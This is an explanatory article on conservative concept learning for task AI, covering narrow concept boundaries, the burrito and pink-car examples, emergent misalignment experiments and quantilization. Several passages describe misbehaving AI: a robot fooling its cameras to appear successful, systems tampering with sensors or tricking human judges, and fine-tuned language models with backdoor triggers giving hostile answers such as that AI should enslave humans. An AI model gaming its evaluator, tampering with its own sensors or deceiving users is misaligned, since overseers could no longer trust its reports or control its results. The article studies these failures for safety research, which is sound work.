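# Conservative concept learning for task AI

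## Task AI and what it must know about human values

Conservative concept learning is a proposed safety method for AI systems that do limited jobs for their users. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Designers would teach the system the goal of a job through examples, and the system would count few things beyond those examples as instances of the goal. It would also notice when the examples leave the intended meaning open, and then ask a person or hold back. The method is attractive because nobody has written a full account of what people care about, and a system that could work safely without one would let its designers put that problem off.

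### Genies and sovereigns

A *task AI* takes one limited job at a time from its users. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a genie, which receives a high-level command, carries it out and "then pauses to await the next command". He contrasted it with a sovereign, which has "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and may pursue very long-range objectives. The two differ in how much say people keep while the system runs, not in power. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, counts even an AI that works on its own in an office as a sovereign. According to the guide, Bostrom thought the distinction was a fine one, since each kind of system could more or less emulate the other.

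Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that a genie, which he calls a task-based AGI (artificial general intelligence), may be easier to build safely than a sovereign. *Task-directed AGI*, a page in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to write, gives four reasons. A task AI can ask its user questions before and during a job, provided that it recognises when something is unclear. It needs only as much power as the job demands, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its jobs come to an end, provided that more effort does not keep producing results the system prefers. Finally, describing how to do one job safely might be simpler than describing everything that matters. "Cure cancer, without killing the patients" is hard to convey to a machine, but perhaps easier than the whole of human value.

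Conservative concept learning depends on that comparison between descriptions. Arbital describes the gain modestly, as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns of moral hazard, because a system that obeys orders tempts the people who give them for as long as they use it.

### Just paint the cars

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, offers a test case. A safe task AI is one that a person can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and that will then just paint the cars pink. The word "just" carries a good deal:

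- The system must pick out the right goal. Someone who shows a webcam a picture of a pink car and says "do this" has supplied only pixels. Those pixels fit the goal of seeing more pink pixels, or of making people take pictures of cars, as well as they fit painted cars.
- It must stop at the cars. It should not paint everything in reach to be sure of catching whatever might count as a car, fill the universe with tiny pink cars, or build a second AI that does so.
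- It must keep its side effects small in the intended sense. Freezing everything nearby would also keep change to a minimum, and so, by some measures, would altering people's brains so that nobody noticed the new colour.
- It must use pink paint, and not white paint under a pink light because white is cheaper. It must avoid poisonous paint, whatever the saving.
- It must not shoot the people who stand between it and a car, or run them over.
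- It must halt on command, along with any machines that it has set going.
- It must not gather resources or improve itself beyond what the job needs, and it should ask before it develops new technology.

Yudkowsky calls the list preliminary. Its items differ in how much *value knowledge* they require, meaning whatever a system must represent about what people care about in order to act acceptably. Halting on command is mostly a matter of engineering. The rule against poisonous paint requires more value knowledge, because a system that follows it must somehow give weight to health, which a price list does not cover. The item about side effects falls in between. It is meant to replace a long catalogue of harms with the supposedly simpler idea of a large effect, but the example of the frozen surroundings shows how much care that idea still needs.

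Nothing on the list requires the system to judge whether pink cars are a good idea, or what the owners would think of them. A sovereign would have to decide that for itself, which takes a lot of knowledge about human values. A task AI leaves the decision to its user, and this is the clearest reduction in what it must know about those values.

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a superintelligent machine would need to learn in detail what people do and do not value before it could safely solve even simple tasks. He considers a system told to find a process that removes cancer cells from a body without harming the patient. That goal, as stated, permits the system to steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnap people for experiments. The system's knowledge of human values would also have to govern its choices. People know that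 natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives, and a machine could likewise understand exactly what its users meant without being inclined to act on it.

### Why examples leave so much out

Writing the rules by hand looks hopeless, so the natural alternative is to show the system examples and let it find the rule. Given examples and counterexamples of a goal, a learner looks for a *concept boundary*, a rule that separates the things it counts as instances from those it does not. Many boundaries will fit any finite set of examples, and a standard learner prefers the simplest. This usually works well, but it also means the learner leaves out any condition that every example happens to satisfy, because adding the condition makes the rule longer without making it fit the examples any better.

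Smiling faces are the classic case. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001, as Soares recounts, that designers train a simple system to recognise positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent system that acts to bring about many of them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* discusses a version with smiles and, to make the case as strong as possible, supposes that the system pursues smiles in the world, not images of them. Every smile in the training examples is on a living person of ordinary size, but no counterexample shows a smile without a person, so the rule the system learns need not require one. The simplest rule therefore also admits tiny molecular smiley faces, and a powerful system that is trying to produce as many smiles as possible has reason to make those, because it can make far more of them.

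The number of copies of a shape that a fixed amount of matter can make grows with the inverse cube of the shape's height. Shrinking the shape from two metres to two micrometres, a factor of a million, allows 10<sup>18</sup> times as many copies. Soares describes the same situation as a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that display happiness, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience has taken place in one small region of this space, where the objects are about two metres tall and matter morally, and the highest counts are far from that region.

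The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe a situation, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. This happens because constraints tie the remaining variables to the ones in the objective. For example, size and number draw on the same matter, so maximising number tends to reduce size. Soares compares this with linear programming, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear limits, where a theorem places the maximum at a corner of the permitted region. He offers the comparison as intuition, not as a proof about goals in general.

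Limiting an AI's goal does not by itself limit the effort it puts into achieving it. Russell's "often" does leave room for exceptions, and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests one that seems to favour task AI. It says the principle is likely to hold when a system pushes its *k* variables to values that would never arise naturally, but that this is less obvious when the variables need only take plausible values. A limited task might fit the second case, but the system could also optimise for certainty, as the post's title suggests. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), gives the example of a system instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips, which might use every resource within reach to be sure it had made that many.

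The usual first response is to patch the goal. If designers require that the happiness come from actual humans, the system might drug them. If they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Soares objects that each patch closes one route while the system goes on maximising the same quantity, and that designers can only patch the routes they have thought of. As evidence that they will miss some, he cites a very weak optimiser, a genetic algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used in 2002 to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines. A simulation containing only the features people had thought relevant would have excluded that solution. One circuit proves little about superintelligent machines, but it does show that even a weak optimiser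 can use variables its designers had not considered.

### The proposal

Conservative concept learning attacks the problem at the point where the simplest rule lets in too much. It has three steps.

The system first learns a *conservative concept*, which has a fairly simple boundary that admits as few things as possible beyond the examples. A conservative concept of a smile might admit only the smiles of real people who feel pleasure. Designers would no longer have to foresee molecular smiley faces and label them as wrong, because these would be unlike every smile in the examples and so fall outside the boundary. Similarly, someone could order a burrito without first showing the system every possible poison.

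The system then looks for unclear cases. An *inductive ambiguity* exists when two or more plausible concepts fit the same examples, as when every photograph of a hidden tank was taken in the same weather. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this step could also serve the purpose of the narrow boundary, if the conservative concept were defined as the set of unambiguously positive instances.

When a case is unclear, the system either sends a *query*, asking a person to label the case or choose an action, or holds back, which the learning literature calls *abstention*. The same idea applies to methods as well as goals. Under *conservative planning*, the system prefers plans whose steps resemble those people have already taken or approved, and it can flag an unfamiliar step for its user to check. In the pink-cars case, a plan to take stars apart to make more cars would stop at that unfamiliar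 step, even if another safeguard had a flaw.

Arbital does not present conservative concepts and planning as a full solution, and its smile example shows why. A system that used both might make people smile by giving them heroin, since heroin is an existing drug with a known effect on human faces. This is closer to the intention than a universe of molecular smiley faces, though it is still terrible. Every element of the plan is familiar, but the system does not know that people care how their happiness comes about. A narrow concept includes that knowledge only if the examples and the features used to compare them happen to reflect it.

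MIRI researchers developed the proposal piecemeal over about two years. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called building agents that reliably learn what to value a vital problem, and the later agenda took the name "inductive ambiguity identification" from them. Soares's 2015 report required a safe learner to find plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no data and query its operators about them. Yudkowsky's Arbital pages then presented conservatism, ambiguity and queries together as parts of the task AI problem. In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues listed "inductive ambiguity identification" and "conservative concepts" as separate research topics. The first concerns cases that the training data leave under-determined. The second concerns how to train a classifier whose concepts exclude *edge cases*, things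 that formally satisfy a concept but differ from its ordinary instances in a way that may matter. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts form a natural kind or only match a loose intuition about caution.

### Less value knowledge, or the same in another place

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favoured training systems to predict what their users would approve, doubted that a genie would be much easier to build than a sovereign. In an exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, he argued that a system cannot carry out instructions well unless it can also predict its user well, because any rule like "do no harm" depends on predicting what the user would call harm. He did not think the predictions had to be perfect. A system needs no complete theory of human value to foresee that its user would not order his own death, and Christiano expected most mistakes to be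 regrettable but harmless. Yudkowsky replied that some parts of what people want are far easier to learn than others. A system might be able to learn a rule such as "avoid needless effects and report the large ones" even if it could not learn the whole of human value, and he thought there was a better than even chance that a sovereign is much harder to build. He also doubted that most mistakes would be harmless, since a strong search might find a plan that a person would approve in error and that would kill them. They disagreed about whether errors would be scattered or optimisation would select for them, and neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

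A difficulty that Soares raised applies even if Yudkowsky is right. A system that asks about every dimension its examples leave open might begin with wind patterns and differences in elevation, and ask whether happy-looking people need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest. To ask the important question first, the system must already have some idea of what people find important. The other steps of the proposal may also depend on knowledge of human values. Whoever chooses the examples may pick only smiles of people who are not on heroin. The features the system uses to compare new cases with old ones are fixed by a person or by earlier training. The person who answers a query has to understand what is at stake, and setting a threshold for caution requires weighing the harm of a mistake against the harm of a delay. It is therefore unclear whether each step removes a need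 for value knowledge or moves that knowledge into the examples, the features, the person asked or the threshold.

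## Learning a narrow concept from examples

The proposal begins with a conservative concept. Arbital's two conditions for such a concept, a simple boundary and as few members as possible, are in tension.

Taylor and colleagues use a screwdriver example to show that either condition alone gives a useless concept. Designers give a system detailed three-dimensional scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver. If the system looks only for the simplest rule, it may settle on something like "a handle, a shaft and a tip that fits a screw". A screwdriver two millimetres long satisfies that rule and may be cheaper and easier to produce. If the system looks only for the smallest set, it accepts only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. It cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver. The designers wanted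 a new, fairly average screwdriver, which requires a concept between these two.

### Four numbers

Arbital uses a small example to show how concepts can vary in simplicity and conservatism. Someone has a rule about numbers in mind, and a learner asks about seven of them. The answers are yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it also admits −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>, which have little else in common with the examples. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and conservative. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is a little more complicated and more conservative. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as conservative as possible, but it is not simple.

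Probability theory offers a way to trade the two conditions against each other. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept itself. A concept with *n* members then gives each member a probability of 1/*n*, and four independent draws a likelihood of (1/*n*)<sup>4</sup>. If any example falls outside the concept, or any counterexample inside it, the likelihood is zero. The University of Edinburgh's *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9* gives an example with numbers between 1 and 100. "Multiples of five" has 20 members in that range, so it gives the pair 10 and 35 a likelihood of 1/20<sup>2</sup>. Under what Tenenbaum calls the *size principle*, smaller concepts that fit the examples become more likely than larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of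 examples.

With the numbers limited to the range from 1 to 100, Arbital's four concepts compare as follows.

| Concept | Members | Likelihood of 3, 5, 13, 19 | Relative to "all odd numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 1 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | 953 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | 2,603 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 24,414 |

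The size principle quickly makes "all odd numbers" unlikely, but it ranks the bare list first. Only the prior, which is the probability the learner gives each concept before seeing any examples, can count against the list. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. A learner that spread its whole initial belief evenly over the 3,921,225 possible lists of four numbers out of a hundred would give this one a prior of 1 in 3,921,225. The list's likelihood is about 9.4 times that of the primes from 3 to 19, so the primes overtake it if their own prior is above roughly 1 in 418,000. Simplicity enters the calculation as a high prior for rules that are short to state.

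One commenter on Arbital's page doubted that the primes count as the simpler option, since a learner would need to see more numbers before the definition of a prime became worth using. Suppose that the prior for "primes from 3 to 19" is the prior for "prime" multiplied by the prior for the interval, and that all 5,050 intervals between 1 and 100 are equally likely. The primes are then more probable than the list of four numbers only if "prime" itself has a prior above about 1 in 83. That is plausible for someone who learned about primes at school. A learner that had to build the idea from scratch would do better to memorise the four numbers, at least until the list grew longer.

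People who build such models usually avoid the problem by leaving out arbitrary lists. Gureckis Lab, a cognitive science group, uses a teaching version of the task whose *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate rules the learner can consider, contains 34 mathematical rules and the 5,050 intervals. Arbital's seven answers rule out every interval, because any interval that contains 3 and 19 also contains 4. Two rules remain, the 50 odd numbers and the 25 primes below 100. They have equal priors, so the odds favour the primes by 2<sup>4</sup> to 1, and the learner gives them a probability of 94 per cent. It would then accept 97, which is far from the examples, because the hypothesis class doesn't include a narrower rule such as "primes from 3 to 19".

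In Arbital's version of the game, the learner chooses which numbers to ask about, so the four positives are not random draws from the concept, and they cluster below 20 only because of the questions it asked. Tenenbaum notes that every concept that fits the examples should then get the same likelihood, whatever its size. The size principle therefore gives no reason to prefer a narrow boundary, and designers who want one have to impose it for the sake of caution.

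### How far beyond the examples

Tenenbaum tested the size principle on six people. They saw dots on a screen, were told that the dots were random examples of healthy cholesterol and insulin levels, and had to guess the rectangle that contained all healthy levels. Over 216 trials, he varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and the range they spanned in each direction. The subjects drew their boundaries further beyond the dots when the dots spanned a wider range, and closer when there were more dots.

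The classic MIN rule picks the smallest rectangle that contains all the examples and accepts nothing outside it. It accepts every new point inside the rectangle, so it does not just memorise the examples. The restriction to rectangles serves as a preference for simplicity. Tenenbaum found that MIN was too cautious to match people's judgements when they had seen few examples. His Bayesian model, which has one free parameter for the expected size of a rectangle, closely matched their average behaviour.

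The model's arithmetic is easy to follow in one dimension. Take *n* examples that span a range *r*, and a prior that favours no particular scale. Adding up the possible intervals, each weighted by prior and likelihood, gives a point at distance *d* beyond the examples a probability of

(1 + *d*/*r*)<sup>−(*n*−1)</sup>

of belonging to the concept. If the learner accepts anything more likely than not to belong, two examples allow a margin as wide as the whole range. Five allow 19 per cent of the range, and fifty allow 1.4 per cent. This suits a person who guesses at word meanings, but it is the wrong attitude for a system that might poison someone, because the learner is most adventurous when it knows least. A designer can raise the bar. If the learner accepts only points that are at least 99 per cent likely to belong, five examples allow a margin of about a quarter of one per cent of the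 range. On this account a conservative concept is a Bayesian concept with a strict threshold, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

### The burrito problem

Arbital's main test for the idea is the burrito problem, in which a task AI has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its designers show it five burritos and five things that are not burritos. The concept it learns has to be wide enough to include a sixth burrito whose molecules differ from those of the first five, and narrow enough to exclude one that contains botulinum toxin.

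A learner that looks only for the simplest boundary has no reason to add "and not poisonous", since none of the five burritos contains poison. It may classify anything burrito-shaped and made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen as a burrito. The designers could label a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the learner may still accept one containing ricin. If they add a ricin example, it may still accept one containing radioactive iodine-131. Negative labels have the same problem as the patches that Soares described.

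A conservative boundary stays close to the examples. None of the examples contained these substances, so the boundary excludes all of them, including poisons that nobody on the project has heard of. The designers only need safe positive examples, which they can get from a kitchen.

It is hard to get both properties from five examples. Suppose the learner measures each burrito on many independent features and applies the MIN rule, which accepts a new object only if it falls inside the range of the examples on every feature. If all burritos vary in the same way, a genuine sixth one falls inside the range of the first five on any single feature with probability 2/3. On ten features it passes with probability (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, less than 2 per cent, so the learner rejects nearly every real burrito. With 10,000 examples, as in the screwdriver case, a genuine new item passes a thousand such tests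 about four times in five. A narrow concept therefore requires many examples, and more of them as the number of features grows. Using fewer features would help, but they have to be the right ones. A lethal amount of botulinum toxin weighs far less than a milligram, so a learner that compares burritos by weight, shape and main ingredients will miss it. Whether anyone can choose the right features without knowing what people care about is a question for later.

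Christiano (2016) thought that the burrito problem conflated two situations. In the first, designers hope that the AI will extend the concept of a burrito in the intended way from examples alone, and he felt hopeless about that. In the second, "burrito" means whatever some real evaluation process would accept, given enough time, and the designers only want the system to avoid mistakes. He saw no need for separate work on conservative concepts in the second situation. If the idea of something that is definitely a burrito is easy to learn, a learner rewarded by the evaluator will learn it without that work, because making definite burritos is a safe way to earn the reward.

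Yudkowsky did not follow this, and asked whether Christiano had in mind a tamper-proof rating machine that knew of every poison. He also thought that cautious generalisation from sample burritos should be much simpler than an ideal standard for judging them. Christiano replied that it depends on how strong the judge must be. If it needs to be only modestly more capable than the producer, the designers can check one case in a hundred and use fifty times the producer's resources on each check, which adds about half to the total resources needed. He admitted that the producer might still find a trick the judge would miss, and called this the biggest open problem in his approach. So the case against separate work on conservatism depends on having a reliable judge, which neither of them could supply.

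### The burrito and its picture

Cameras and other sensors give only indirect evidence about a burrito. A poisonous burrito and a safe one can produce identical images, so a tight boundary around the images would still include the poisonous one. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary drawn around what the system models as the causes of its sensory data.

Taylor and colleagues give the example of designers who train a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. Putting a sandwich in the room would satisfy all three and fit the training data, but so would holding a realistic photograph in front of the camera, placing a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person.

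Their suggested remedy starts from one state of the world, G, in which a sandwich is certainly present, for example because a person has just put it there. The system learns a function φ that compresses each state S into a short list of numbers, and it scores S by how close φ(S) is to φ(G). If φ keeps what the system needs to predict future observations, it will distinguish a real sandwich from a photograph of one, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. But the system might unplug its sensors and connect them to a virtual world that shows a sandwich whatever it does. All its future observations would then match those from a real sandwich, and φ may treat the two states as the same. To prevent this, Taylor and colleagues propose that φ should change only slowly from one moment to the next. Just before the switch, the system could still look at the empty table, so φ places that state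 far from G. If φ cannot change abruptly, it must also place the state just after the switch far from G. They present this argument as plausible but not yet formal.

### Candidate methods

No algorithm yet produces conservative concepts on demand, but several come close to parts of the definition. The plainest is an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, which a contributor to the discussion on Arbital wrote as

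loss = 100(1 − λ) · (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) · (false negative rate) + λ · (complexity),

where λ sets the weight of simplicity. Another contributor had already objected that every classifier tries to avoid false positives and that the hard part is to say how. The screwdriver data make the objection concrete. They include no tiny screwdriver with a negative label, so the overly simple rule commits no false positives in training, and a hundred times zero is still zero. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, has the same weakness according to Taylor and colleagues, because by default it too learns a simple separation.

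One-class methods learn from positive examples alone. David Tax and Robert Duin's support vector data description, from 2004, finds the smallest sphere in a chosen feature space that holds most of the examples. A parameter controls how many examples it may leave out to make the sphere smaller. This is nearly the definition of a conservative concept written as an optimisation problem, since minimising the radius keeps the concept small and the spherical shape keeps it simple. Novelty detection, a related family of methods, estimates how probable an object is under the concept and accepts the object if that probability is above a threshold. Tenenbaum points out that the right threshold can differ by many orders of magnitude between concepts, and that choosing it in a principled way requires negative examples. Setting the sphere's parameter raises a similar difficulty, and how well the sphere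 fits the concept also depends on the feature space.

Open-category classifiers sort an object into one of several known classes or reject it as unknown. Designers cannot teach the "unknown" label in the usual way, because it covers everything the training set left out and no sample represents it. Many methods therefore reuse a classifier trained on the known classes and reject an input when the classifier has low confidence or when the input lies far from the training data in the classifier's internal features. Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both signals are poor ways to detect unknown inputs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them, and a picture of an aeroplane may happen to have many of those features. The paper also reports that larger models and more data did not fix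 this problem.

Generative models learn to produce objects like the examples, and some also estimate how probable a given object is. That estimate can be an unreliable test of whether an object fits a narrow concept. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. In generative adversarial networks, one network is trained to make objects and another, the critic, is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Taylor and colleagues see a practical obstacle here, since it is often easier to detect a difference than to remove it. If the system lacks the exact shade of paint on the example screwdrivers, the critic can reject everything it makes.

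One way around that obstacle is to compare objects only on the features that matter. Dimensionality reduction compresses each example to a short description, and the system then makes new objects that resemble the examples in that description but may differ elsewhere. The paint problem goes away if the description omits the shade. But the description may also omit something important, or the compressing network may assign a normal description to a very strange object. Taylor and colleagues hoped that anomaly detection, which flags objects unlike the bulk of the data, would catch such cases, but a detector that relies on the same features can miss the same things. These problems get worse when a system searches hard for objects that pass, as the next section explains.

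Taylor and colleagues' idea is to keep only the unambiguous positives, those that every plausible concept accepts. Arbital's numbers also show how this would work. If the plausible concepts are "odd from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19", the learner accepts the seven primes and leaves out 9 and 15, as a cautious learner should. If the bare list also counts as plausible, only 3, 5, 13 and 19 remain, and the learner is back to memorising. If it considers too few concepts, it accepts things that it should doubt. The method therefore needs the same judgement about which concepts are simple enough to consider.

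### Narrow training of language models

Fine-tuning a large language model can directly test whether narrow examples produce narrow behaviour. This continues a finished model's training on a small extra set of examples, usually to teach it one task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without disclosing them. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions that they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 6 per cent of the time.

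In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user asked for it openly, for a class on computer security. The model had therefore learned something closer to "deceive the user" than to "write code with holes". In another variant, the training data contained insecure code when a trigger phrase was present and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and behaved normally without it. The contrasting examples taught the model when to misbehave, but they did not limit the misbehaviour to code.

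Other kinds of training data produced a stronger effect than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, and obtained misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in models with half a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50 per cent when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026.

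These results show that the effect is real but don't explain why models learn the broad lesson instead of the narrow one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and their co-workers trained a model to give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise. This worked only when they added a KL divergence penalty, which kept the fine-tuned model's answers in other domains close to those of the original model. The broad solution fitted the bad medical advice better than the narrow one for the same amount of change to the model, and it was more robust to perturbation. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back towards the broad solution.

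The same choice between "all odd numbers" and narrower concepts arises here in a system with billions of parameters. "Give harmful advice" fits the medical examples as well as "give harmful advice about medicine" does, and learning it takes less change to the model. The penalty works as a smallness condition, but as with the poisoned burritos, it requires more from the designers. They have to supply text from the domains where nothing should change, and the penalty offers less protection in domains they leave out.

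These experiments used harmful data, and a model that has read much of the internet may already have a general concept of a malicious adviser that a few thousand examples can activate. Training on harmless narrow tasks may generalize less, so the results do not show that every narrow lesson becomes a broad one. The same tendency might even help with the burrito, where the designers want the set of acceptable burritos to stay narrow but would want a lesson about botulinum toxin to generalize to ricin.

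## Producing a new instance under strong optimisation

A learned concept can classify every test example correctly and still be a poor guide for making new instances. A classifier is applied to objects that people give it, most of which are ordinary. A system that has to make a burrito searches through possible objects and builds one that the concept accepts, usually the one that scores highest or costs least to make. If the concept also accepts objects that are not burritos, the search can find one of those, and the concept can't be used to detect the mistake.

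Suppose a classifier accepts every real burrito and wrongly accepts one in a million other things. It would look almost perfect on a test set of half burritos and half other food. Now suppose the system searches among ways of arranging a kilogram of matter, and only one in a billion of these is a burrito. The classifier would accept about a thousand other things for each burrito, so an accepted object picked at random would almost never be a burrito. A narrower boundary improves the odds only if it excludes a larger fraction of the mistakes than of the burritos.

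### What a search finds

Taylor and colleagues reject the approach of training a classifier on positive and negative examples and then building whatever it accepts with the highest confidence. Their reason is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong, and which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy studied in 2014. Training works when the negative examples resemble the negatives that the system will meet later, but a search for the highest confidence leads to odd cases that the training set hardly covers.

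A simple model shows why a deliberate change to an input can affect a classifier much more than an accidental one. Suppose a picture is made of 150,000 numbers and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size. If random noise moves each number up or down by a tiny amount, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes in proportion to the square root of 150,000. If someone instead moves each number by the same amount in whichever direction raises the score, nothing cancels, and the score changes in proportion to 150,000. The deliberate change is therefore nearly 390 times as effective. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example shows how a classifier can cope well with ordinary noise and still do badly on inputs found by searching for a high score.

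Designers can add adversarial examples to the training data, but they then have to label many strange objects correctly, which people find hard. Taylor and colleagues also noted in 2016 that models trained this way, including the neural networks of the time, still had more adversarial examples.

The same thing can happen to a robot that nobody is attacking. A contributor to the discussion on Arbital relayed a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group demonstrated a task, probably putting a block into a slot, and trained a robot to recognise success. They then trained it to produce something it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. The contributor thought the group had solved the problem by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints. That repair worked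 because people could see what had gone wrong. Taylor and colleagues expect such loopholes to be subtler and more numerous in realistic tasks, and more capable systems to be better at finding them.

### The most burrito-like thing, or the likeliest burrito

In March 2016, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued on Arbital about what a system should aim for when it makes a burrito. Christiano (2016) suggested that it should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and make the thing most likely to be a burrito instead of the most burrito-like thing. Suppose the system considers three concepts, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A strange object might score higher than any real burrito on the first concept but fail the other two, so its probability of being a burrito is 0.5. An ordinary burrito that satisfies all three has a probability of 1, so the system makes that one.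 It behaves cautiously without being told to keep its concept narrow. Christiano added that this depends on having a good distribution.

Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches were equivalent. He imagined training data in which fresh burritos are positive examples and stale ones are negative. The simplest concept that separates them sets no upper limit on freshness. A system that maximises the probability of a positive label might therefore produce an object with no trace of staleness, or one that goes further in that direction than any real burrito. Yudkowsky did not think it obvious that the mixture would include the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh. If no concept in the mixture includes such a limit, the object is positive under all of them, and its probability is 1 as well.

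Yudkowsky also worried that the system might learn a model of how people classify burritos and then show them a weird object whose appearance made them suddenly certain it was a burrito. He allowed that a learner imaginative enough to consider many hypotheses, and to satisfy all of them, might be conservative anyway. For systems not far above human ability, he thought it might be easier to build in the caution directly.

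Three days later, Christiano turned to his argument that a learner rewarded by a good judge needs no separate work on conservatism. The argument shows that making only definite burritos earns a high reward, but it leaves open whether another policy earns more. An object that fools the judge earns as much reward as a real burrito, and training may favour it if it is easier to make or looks more convincing.

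Christiano tentatively thought that the judge need only be modestly more powerful than the producer. He noted that the judge can evaluate the steps of a plan before the producer takes them, so nobody has to eat the burrito to test it. It can also inspect the producer's computation and change the training to make that computation easier to understand. If the judge could use everything the producer knew, the object it rated highest would also be the one the producer expected to be best. Otherwise, even a judge that is smarter overall can be fooled.

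Christiano's spot checks can teach a producer not to cheat, but they do little against a single bad object. If the judge checks one burrito in a hundred, a poisoned one has a 99% chance of going unchecked. The scheme therefore relies on what the producer learned from earlier checks. An experiment might not settle the disagreement in time. According to another comment in the Arbital discussion, a toy system may seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because its test problems are just like its training problems. If the toy system fails, its defenders can reply that more predictive power would fix the problem.

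### Quantilization

Another approach limits how hard the system searches, without correcting the concept's mistakes. Bostrom suggested a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result passes a threshold. Taylor and colleagues object that an extreme plan can pass the threshold too. A system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent certainty might first consider making as many as physically possible, and that plan qualifies.

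Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative in 2015, which she called *quantilization*. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by its own score, which may be flawed, and then chooses at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping the relative weights. If *q* is 1, it imitates the trusted source. As *q* approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only among actions the source might take.

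The safety guarantee follows in two steps. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The best fraction has a total probability of *q*, so choosing only from that fraction divides the probability of each action in it by *q*. Every other action gets a probability of zero. For every action, then,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

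Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does and that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the trusted distribution's. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it.

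With *q* = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.001, the limit on expected cost is 0.1. Suppose a trusted source is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which is a catastrophe with a cost of 1. Someone who imitates the source causes the catastrophe once in a thousand times. If a flawed score ranks the catastrophe first, a maximiser chooses it every time. A quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans, so it chooses the catastrophe once in ten times, a hundred times as often as the imitator. Drawing 100 actions from the trusted source and keeping the highest-scoring one has the same limit, because the chance of keeping an action cannot exceed 100 times its chance in a single draw.

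Taylor also showed that no method with this guarantee scores higher than a quantilizer. If a method gave some action a higher probability than *D*(*a*)/*q*, a cost on that action alone would break the limit. A method therefore scores best by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

### What the trusted distribution must contain

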